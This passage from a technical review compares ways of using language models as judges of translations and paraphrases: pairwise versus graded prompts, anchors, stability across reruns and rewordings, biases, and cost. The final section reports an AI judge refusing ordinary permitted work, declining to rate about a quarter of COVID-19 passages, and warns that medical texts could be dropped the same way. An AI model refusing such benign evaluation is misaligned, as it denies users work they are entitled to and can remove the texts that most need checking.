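However, it forces every result onto a single line. If B had beaten A 20–10, each candidate would have 30 wins out of 60, and the model would give all three the same strength. Three equally good candidates would get the same result. A user who sees only the strengths can't tell a cycle from a tie, so it is worth checking how well they predict the individual pairs. (And if one candidate wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so the software needs some limit.)

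Rankings of whole systems are less prone to cycles, because results for many texts average out. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chat models once they had averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. But when they compared every model with a single baseline, the ranking still depended on which baseline they used. When they compared all the models with one another and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the Spearman correlation with a large ranking based on human votes rose from 0.950 to 0.964. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines comparisons from several judges and estimates how reliable each judge is.

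### Comparing against fixed anchors

Bradley–Terry strengths are relative. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, so three excellent translations and three terrible ones could get the same strengths if the gaps between them were the same. Including candidates of known quality can make the strengths easier to interpret.

Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, use such anchors for translation between Japanese and English. They chose 20 models with win rates spread from about 2% to 96% and froze their translations of 70 texts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares a new model's translation of each text with all 20, which makes 1,400 choices. A Bradley–Terry fit combines these with the stored results among the anchors, and a formula turns the new model's strength into a score from 0 to 10:

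score = 10 / (1 + e^−(θ − average θ))

A model of average strength scores 5. Each new model is fitted separately, so its score can't change when another model is added later. On a leaderboard where all the models are compared with one another, scores may drift as new models join.

The anchors show where a model ranks among known systems, but not whether a particular translation is correct. The prompt also covers eight qualities, including naturalness and tone, so a high score doesn't reflect meaning alone. The judge's own translations form the anchor with the second-highest win rate, behind those of another Gemini model. Both may deserve their places, but their ranking is a reason to repeat the test with a different judge. Lin and Lensenmayer report that the judge was comparable to bilingual native speakers on a subset of the texts, but they give no figures.

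Comparing every candidate with the same anchor text may be enough if the judge reports how large the difference is. *PEAR* can compare every system with a single fixed translation, and its rank among other metrics hardly changed whether that anchor was a human translation or the output of one of six machine systems, including one far worse than the rest. Almost any translation would beat that weak anchor, so a judgment that only picks a winner would reveal little about how the systems differ, but a graded difference can still show which translation beats it by more.

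### Does comparison improve agreement on translations?

The most current test keeps the judge and the instructions nearly the same and changes how many translations it sees. Popov and colleagues had three models mark errors in English–Russian translations and score their accuracy and fluency, either one translation at a time or with two translations of the same text in one prompt. Even with two in view, the model wrote a separate report on each and never had to name a winner. The researchers compared the reports afterwards to see which translation came out ahead. The table shows how often this matched the ranking by professional linguists on 300 pairs, based on the errors each side had marked:

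| Judge | One at a time | Side by side | Change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 68.3% | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 73.3% | +16 |

Gemini came close to the 75.3% rate at which the linguists agreed with one another. The gains for the other two judges are negligible, and even Gemini's gain of 16 isn't overwhelming evidence in a sample of 300 pairs.

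The accuracy scores are more relevant to meaning because the protocol scores accuracy separately from fluency. On accuracy, all three judges did better with the side-by-side version. Claude's agreement on which translation was more accurate rose from 68.3% to 71.0%, and Gemini's rose from 59.3% to 67.0%. Agreement between linguists was 67.3%.

The judges did not get better at finding errors, though. Side by side, Gemini found 32.5% of the errors that the linguists had marked, down from 38.9%, while the share of its marks that matched theirs rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. The same shift towards fewer, safer marks appeared with the other judges. That needn't hurt a ranking. If both translations make the same mistake, leaving it out of both reports doesn't change which is better, and a judge that reads them together may concentrate on the differences. Someone who wants a list of errors to fix still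 needs the mistakes they share. (The effect on people was different. Less specialized human raters in the same study found more errors when they saw the translations side by side.)

Two features limit what the experiment shows about pairwise prompts. Both versions ask for a list of errors, so the experiment tests the effect of showing the translations together, not of asking the judge to answer "A" or "B". The linguists also saw the two translations together, which may have made it easier for a judge that saw both to match their judgements. Reversing the order of the translations made no significant difference, unlike in *FiRE*. This may be partly because the models are newer and partly because the judge reports on each translation separately, so it has to find an error in a translation before it can mark it down.

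*PEAR* offers the cleanest comparison, although it tests trained metrics. It compares metrics that read two translations together with versions that read one at a time, using the same underlying model and the same human scores. On three language pairs from WMT 2024, reading two together raised pairwise accuracy, with tie calibration, from 57.2% to 57.9% for the smaller model and from 57.6% to 58.1% for the larger one. A measure of how well the metrics ranked whole systems rose by about one point. These gains are small but statistically significant. Joint reading helped a little even though the human labels were scores rather than choices between translations.

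Gao and colleagues report much larger gaps. On faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1's choices agreed with the annotators in 64.8% of the English–Chinese pairs that had a human winner. GEMBA-MQM, which lists the errors in one translation at a time, agreed in 37.9% with its original GPT-3.5 model and 30.8% with DeepSeek-R1. But GEMBA-MQM ties two translations when it marks no errors in either or equally serious errors in both, and this test counts every tie as wrong. Results far below 50% suggest that ties were common. On English–German data whose labels came from error marks, the faithfulness gap nearly disappeared. Pairwise choices by another model, QwQ-32B, agreed with the labels 67.0% of the time, and GEMBA-MQM agreed 65.3% of the time. The study didn't test an LLM judge that simply grades each translation from 0 to 100, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from comparing.

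Asking about one quality at a time made DeepSeek-R1 slightly more accurate. When it picked an overall winner directly, it was right 64.3% of the time on English–Chinese and 66.7% on Russian–Chinese. Combining its separate verdicts on faithfulness, fluency and style raised these figures to 65.3% and 70.1%. The separate verdicts also show which of these qualities a translation won on. The translation system ALMA-13B-R scored well on a popular trained metric, but it ranked second from last on faithfulness in the pairwise comparisons.

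### When a comparison distorts the scores

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, obtained a worse result on translation. Their method pairs the candidates at random, has the judge score both from 0 to 100 in one prompt, and sends the higher scorer to the next round. A candidate's final score is the average of all the scores it received. These are the correlations with human scores on 2,100 translations from WMT:

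| Judge | Scored alone | Knockout | Knockout, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.268 |

The two small judges improved but started so low that they remained nearly useless. The only judge that scored single translations reasonably well got much worse. Sandan and colleagues suggest that the other translations added noise to a task that a large model already handles well. The same method helped on university exam answers, where another answer may supply knowledge that the judge lacks.

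Another possible reason is that a candidate's score depends on the rival shown with it. Suppose "The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays" scores 80 against the umbrella sentence and then 50 against "opens at midday", for a final average of 65. "The pharmacy opens at noon at weekends" is compared with "opens at midday" in the first round, scores 50 and is eliminated. Human raters scored these two candidates the same in the earlier example, so their final scores differ only because of the draw. Knockout scoring lacks a stable scale, which pairwise prompts don't need, but it uses the scores as if they were on one. This can't be the full explanation, since Sandan and colleagues report the same pattern in their results for picking the better of two candidates.

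They also found that scores agreed less well with human judgments for translations that survived the first round. With the 70B judge and a single presentation order, the correlation was 0.27 for translations eliminated in that round and 0.12 for the survivors. The survivors are mostly the better translations, and correlations tend to fall when items differ less in quality, so the lower figure needn't mean that further comparisons do harm.

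### Can the contrast mislead the judge?

The best-known evidence against pairwise judging concerns chat answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, used 319 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. They compared this adversarial set with MT-Bench, a collection of ordinary chat answers. The judges either chose between two answers or graded each one alone:

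| Judge | Adversarial, graded | Adversarial, chosen | MT-Bench, graded | MT-Bench, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it chose between the adversarial answers, so the attractive answer misled it. Jeong and colleagues argue that a direct comparison draws attention to superficial qualities that are easy to compare. They read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the bad answer, even though the judge had chosen it.

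Ties may again explain part of the reversal between the two datasets. On the adversarial set, the researchers used the probability-weighted average of the possible grades, which rarely ties, but on MT-Bench they used the printed grades, which can often tie. If many of GPT-4o's printed grades were equal, that would help explain its fall from 88% to 52% when grading each candidate alone. The loss from choosing between candidates on the adversarial set is more convincing, but it shrinks from 16 points with the weakest judge to 2 points, or about six pairs, with the strongest. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the loss may be small for the best current judges.

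The study's remedy resembles the two-step method for translations. The judge first analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and chooses. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, matching the accuracy of its grades, but lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench by about three points.

That study did not test judgments of whether two texts mean the same thing, but a wrong paraphrase can also look attractive. Suppose the source is "The pharmacy opens at noon on Saturdays". A judge that compared candidates on closeness of wording would choose "The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays" over "On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday", while a judge that compared "open until" with "opens at" would not. Tests on pairs like those in PAWS, with both a faithful and an unfaithful candidate for each source, could show which happens more often.

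A judge may also favor whichever candidate is more familiar to it. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 preferred translations by earlier models from their own families more often than people or other judges did, including on faithfulness. This bias can also affect separate scores, but even a slight bias can decide the winner when two candidates are close.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a related bias towards English. They gave seven judges exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was the English one, so they leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favored English and others favored the language of the question.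 How predictable the wording was for the model explained only part of these preferences.

That experiment tested factual knowledge, not equivalence. Two translations of one text are normally in the same language, so a preference for English would matter mainly when one of them leaves words untranslated. The results for pairs of answers in the same language are more relevant to translation. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to guessing, so showing two candidates together doesn't help much in a language the judge handles poorly.

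## How stable is each format, and what does it cost?

A judge can change its answer even when the texts stay the same. Suppose it gives "The pharmacy opens around noon on Saturdays" a 4 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday. If the prompt was identical, the judge is noisy, and averaging several runs will come close to its typical grade. If the user changed the prompt from "Rate how well the candidate keeps the meaning" to "How well does the candidate keep the meaning?", repeating either version won't remove the difference, because each wording may have its own typical grade.

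### Running the same prompt again

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when the top tokens are almost equally probable.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two chat answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times over, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice for that question. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 steadiest questions and 23.6% on the other 15. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are probably higher than a typical user would see, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied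 between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the disagreement.

The same judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A preference based on one pair of scores would therefore also have been unreliable. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices produce winners where there is almost no difference in quality. But the direct comparison may have revealed finer differences than the scores did, and the study has no human labels to check this against.

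Yes/no judges can be much steadier when the question is clear. The test closest to paraphrase is *CoSE-E* (2026), a speech recognition benchmark in which a model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Over three runs, the verdict changed for at most 0.5% of items in any of five language pairs. In *L2-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 76 criteria for language teaching three times. None of its verdicts changed when the prompt included reference guidance, and 3.9% changed when it didn't.

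Verdicts that change between runs tend to be borderline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that returns a probability with each verdict. Over five runs on one dataset, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in every case the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A user who can see the probabilities can therefore rerun only the borderline cases.

A graded scale has more boundaries between answers than a yes/no question, so a judge's answer has more chances to change between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each chat answer from 12 judges at a temperature of 0.7. Even for the best judges, about a quarter of the ratings differed from the one the judge gave most often. Strong models are more consistent at a temperature of zero, though some more than others. *A Two-Phase Stability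 Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 exam essays three times. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Repeating a prompt and taking the majority answer helps least on the hardest cases. If a judge picks A 90% of the time, one call gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and a majority of three calls gives it 97% of the time. If the judge picks A only 60% of the time, a majority of three calls gives A 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven gives it 75% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, matching the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average took 11 calls, and reaching 90% on the 15 unsteady questions took 15. If ties are acceptable, a 60–40 split is a good reason to declare one.

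The majority answer can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) ran each of two small judges three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3% of the time, but Qwen agreed better with people.

Much of this noise cancels out when someone compares whole systems. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome for 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point.

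### Rewording the instruction

The broadest test of rewording is by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also ran each instruction twice. The cost of rewording is the drop from the judge's agreement with itself on a repeated prompt to its agreement across the two wordings. (They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the correct candidate always came first in pairwise items.)

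In the table below, the third column is the median over the judges, worked out from the published results. The last column is the average drop, leaving out any judge that repeated its own answers less than 90% of the time on that task:

| Format | Question | Same answer when repeated | Drop when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is the statement correct? | 99% | 5.7 points |
| A or B | Which passage is more relevant? | 97% | 3.4 points |
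| A or B | Which chat answer is better? | 98% | 4.5 points |
| 1 to 5 | How coherent is the summary? | 94% | 18.1 points |
| The same grades, reduced to high (4–5) or low (1–3) | How coherent is the summary? | not given | 7.4 points |

Grades appear three times as sensitive to wording as yes/no verdicts, but each format has a different task, and coherence may be harder to judge than factual correctness. The last row helps to separate the effect of format from that of task, because it reduces the same answers about the same summaries to two levels. This removes 59% of the drop, so most of the instability comes from having five possible answers. The remaining drop is only slightly larger than the one for yes/no. The differences between yes/no and the two A/B tasks are too small to rank those formats.

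The changes in grade were also mostly small. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured agreement between wordings with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and found a median of 0.82. A yes/no format can hide shifts of this size. If rewording lowers a judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the printed verdict is still "Yes", whereas a similar shift on a Likert scale could turn a 5 into a 4.

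A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because its agreement with itself is already low, so rewording can't reduce it much further. Six of the 25 judges, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, gave the same coherence grade less than 80% of the time when the prompt didn't change, even at a temperature of zero. Rewording lowered agreement by only 2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5 points for GLM-5.2.

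Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects when they tested five wordings of each prompt. Their judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, all run at near-zero temperature. Repeating one prompt five times gave a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89. One task, grading from 1 to 5 how much information a text shares with a reference, is close to judging equivalence. Across the five wordings of that prompt, kappa averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80 over a mix of tasks.

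Part of the drop may come from rewordings that change the question slightly. In one yes/no prompt, the judge decides whether a reply is "understandable". In its variant, the standard is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably higher. People who compared the wordings rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. The instructions in *JudgeSense* differ less from one another, which could explain why its effects are smaller. It is hard to reword a question about meaning without changing how strict it is, as the three paraphrase questions showed earlier.

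In Subasic and colleagues' data, which format is more stable depends on the measure. Answers were the same across all five wordings for 32% of the yes/no items and 14% of the graded ones. After correction for chance agreement, the graded format was more stable, with a kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.21 for yes/no. They still recommend using a single wording for yes/no questions, because the original wording matched the majority 94.7% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 32%. If answers differed across wordings on the other 68% of items, an average wording could have matched the majority at most 86% of the time, so the original must have matched it unusually often.

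Rewording the prompt changed many individual grades but hardly affected how well the judge agreed with people overall. On the shared-information task, the correlation with human scores was 0.42 for the original wording and 0.44 for the best one. Averaging the grades from all five wordings raised it to 0.54, which suggests that much of the effect of wording is noise that cancels out. The team didn't test whether averaging five runs of a single wording at a higher temperature would have done as well.

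### When the prompt changes more than its wording

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares prompting strategies such as adding scored examples, a professional role or step-by-step reasoning, and translating the instructions into the language of the text. Four open-weight judges used up to nine strategies to give over a million grades from 1 to 5, across 27 languages and four tasks, including translation. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in grades, and the choice of strategy explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from strategies affecting judges differently.

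Translating the instructions raised Gemma 3 27B's average grade by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. For texts in Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points, more than half the length of the scale. On machine translations involving 11 African languages, the translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with human scores (0.46) and Aya its lowest (0.22).

Most of the other texts in the study were human-written references, and many grades were close to 5, so the strategies could differ only a little. The percentages could be higher on ordinary machine output. Even so, a prompt that works well with one judge needs retesting before use with another.

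### Counting the calls

For 500 source sentences with six translations each, a pointwise judge needs 3,000 calls, one per translation. Six translations form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 7,500 calls, or 15,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. In general, N sources with n translations each take N × n pointwise calls, or N × n × (n − 1) pairwise calls with both orders. With 20 translations of each of the 500 sentences, that is 10,000 pointwise calls and 190,000 pairwise calls.

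Several designs reduce the number of comparisons:

| Design, for 6 translations of 500 sources | Calls |
|---|---|
| Grade or yes/no verdict for each translation | 3,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 15,000 |
| Three pairs per source, both orders | 3,000 |
| Knockout within each source, both orders | 5,000 |
| One fixed anchor per source, both orders | 6,000 |
| Two fixed anchors per source, both orders | 12,000 |

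Sampling three pairs per source takes no more calls than grading. With six systems, the pairs can be rotated so that every system is compared with every other once in five sources. Over 500 sources, each pair of systems is then compared 100 times instead of 500, which raises the standard error of a win rate near 50% from about 2.2 percentage points to 5. That is enough to separate systems of clearly different quality, but it won't identify the best translation of each sentence, because the three winners are never compared with each other. A knockout finds a winner in five comparisons, though one wrong choice can eliminate the best candidate.

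Anchors save calls only if there are few of them. With k anchors, each source takes k × n comparisons instead of n × (n − 1)/2, so for six translations, three anchors need more calls than comparing all the pairs. The 20 anchors that Lin and Lensenmayer used would take 60,000 calls here, even with each pair judged in only one order. Anchors are more useful when someone adds another system to a long list. Judging a seventh system in both orders takes 1,000 more calls with one anchor, compared with 6,000 for all pairs. Grading it takes 500.

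Sampling can also depend on how difficult each pair is to judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent choices mostly involve candidates of similar quality, and that these comparisons often matter least for recovering a ranking. If so, repeating every unstable comparison is a poor use of calls for ranking systems, though it may be worthwhile for someone choosing which of two translations to publish.

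Repetition and extra questions multiply these totals. Asking for 3,000 grades in five wordings each takes 15,000 calls, and a 25-question checklist takes 75,000 if each question is a separate call. To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first answer will match the majority of the five wordings. They estimate that this reduces the average from five calls to about two. That estimate holds only if nearly all first answers match the majority, as they did for yes/no questions. For grades, only 44% did, so the average would be about three calls, by a rough calculation from the classifier's published error rates.

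Putting many items into one prompt may save money, but it may also make the judge less stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that submitted items in batches of fifty. Its agreement with itself on repeated prompts fell from 100% to 91% for yes/no verdicts and from 99.8% to 68.4% for coherence grades. The program did not expose the temperature setting, so batching may not be the only cause.

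### Running time and written reasoning

Calls also differ in how long they take. Lemesle and colleagues report these running times, in minutes, for the judges in their comparison of formats:

| Task | Judge | Yes/no or choice | Likert | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French paraphrase | Phi-4 | 23 | not run | 3.6 |
| French paraphrase | Llama 3 | 48 | not run | 17 |
| Nile to English | Phi-4 | 11 | 10 | 1.4 |
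| Nile to English | Llama 3 | 22 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Scientific revision | Phi-4 | 40 | 51 | 9 |
| Scientific revision | Llama 3 | 124 | 141 | 33 |

At the speed of the French test, Phi-4 would take about 36 minutes to generate 3,000 verdicts, three hours for 15,000, and less than 6 minutes to compute 3,000 likelihood scores. (Llama 3 ran on two processors, and on three for its likelihood scores on revision, so its saving there is smaller than the times suggest.)

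Pairwise choices and Likert grades took almost the same time on Nile, probably because the translations came in sets of three, and each set needs three choices or three grades. With six candidates, the choices would have taken much longer than the grades. Likert was slower on revision, perhaps because each comparison needs two grades but only one choice.

The likelihood score saves time because the model reads the prompt but generates no text. The other prompts required an answer in JSON, a structured text format, so the model had to generate brackets, a label and quotation marks around each "Yes". Lemesle and colleagues estimate that their score takes about as much computation as generating one token. A judge that generated only "Yes" should therefore be nearly as fast.

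Asking for a written explanation with each grade can cost as much as switching from grades to all pairs in both orders. Suppose the instructions take 150 tokens and each sentence takes 30, so that a pointwise prompt has 210 tokens and a pairwise prompt has 240. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, 3,000 grades with 200-token explanations cost as much as 3.6 million input tokens, and 15,000 pairwise choices without explanations cost as much as about 3.7 million.

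However, leaving out the reasoning may change the results. In the Arena-Hard test, asking the judge for the label alone changed the outcome for nearly half the prompts, more than twice as many as changed when the original setup was rerun. It also lowered the overall score by about 4 points. *Behind Aggregate Scores* doesn't establish which setup was closer to human preferences.

### Answers that software can't read

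A judge also wastes time when it ignores the requested format. In *JudgeSense*, grades were the least stable answers but the easiest to read. No judge returned an unreadable coherence grade more than 0.8% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest rate of unreadable yes/no verdicts, at 11.4%, while most judges had none. The A/B tasks caused the most formatting problems. On passage relevance, Gemma 4 31B returned something other than "A" or "B" in 9.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 22.4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so formatting errors explain part of the drops for the A/B tasks.

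The prompt's wording also matters. Sonnet's rate was 32.7% for one set of relevance prompts and 12.2% for the reworded set. Two of the five templates don't require a single-letter answer. A more lenient parser might recover some of these answers, and using a provider that can enforce a fixed output structure avoids the problem.

Refusals are harder to fix. The relevance passages were about COVID-19, and Sonnet declined to judge 24.7% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. A judge could also refuse to assess translations of medical leaflets, and dropping those items would remove some of the sensitive texts in which a mistranslation could do the most harm.
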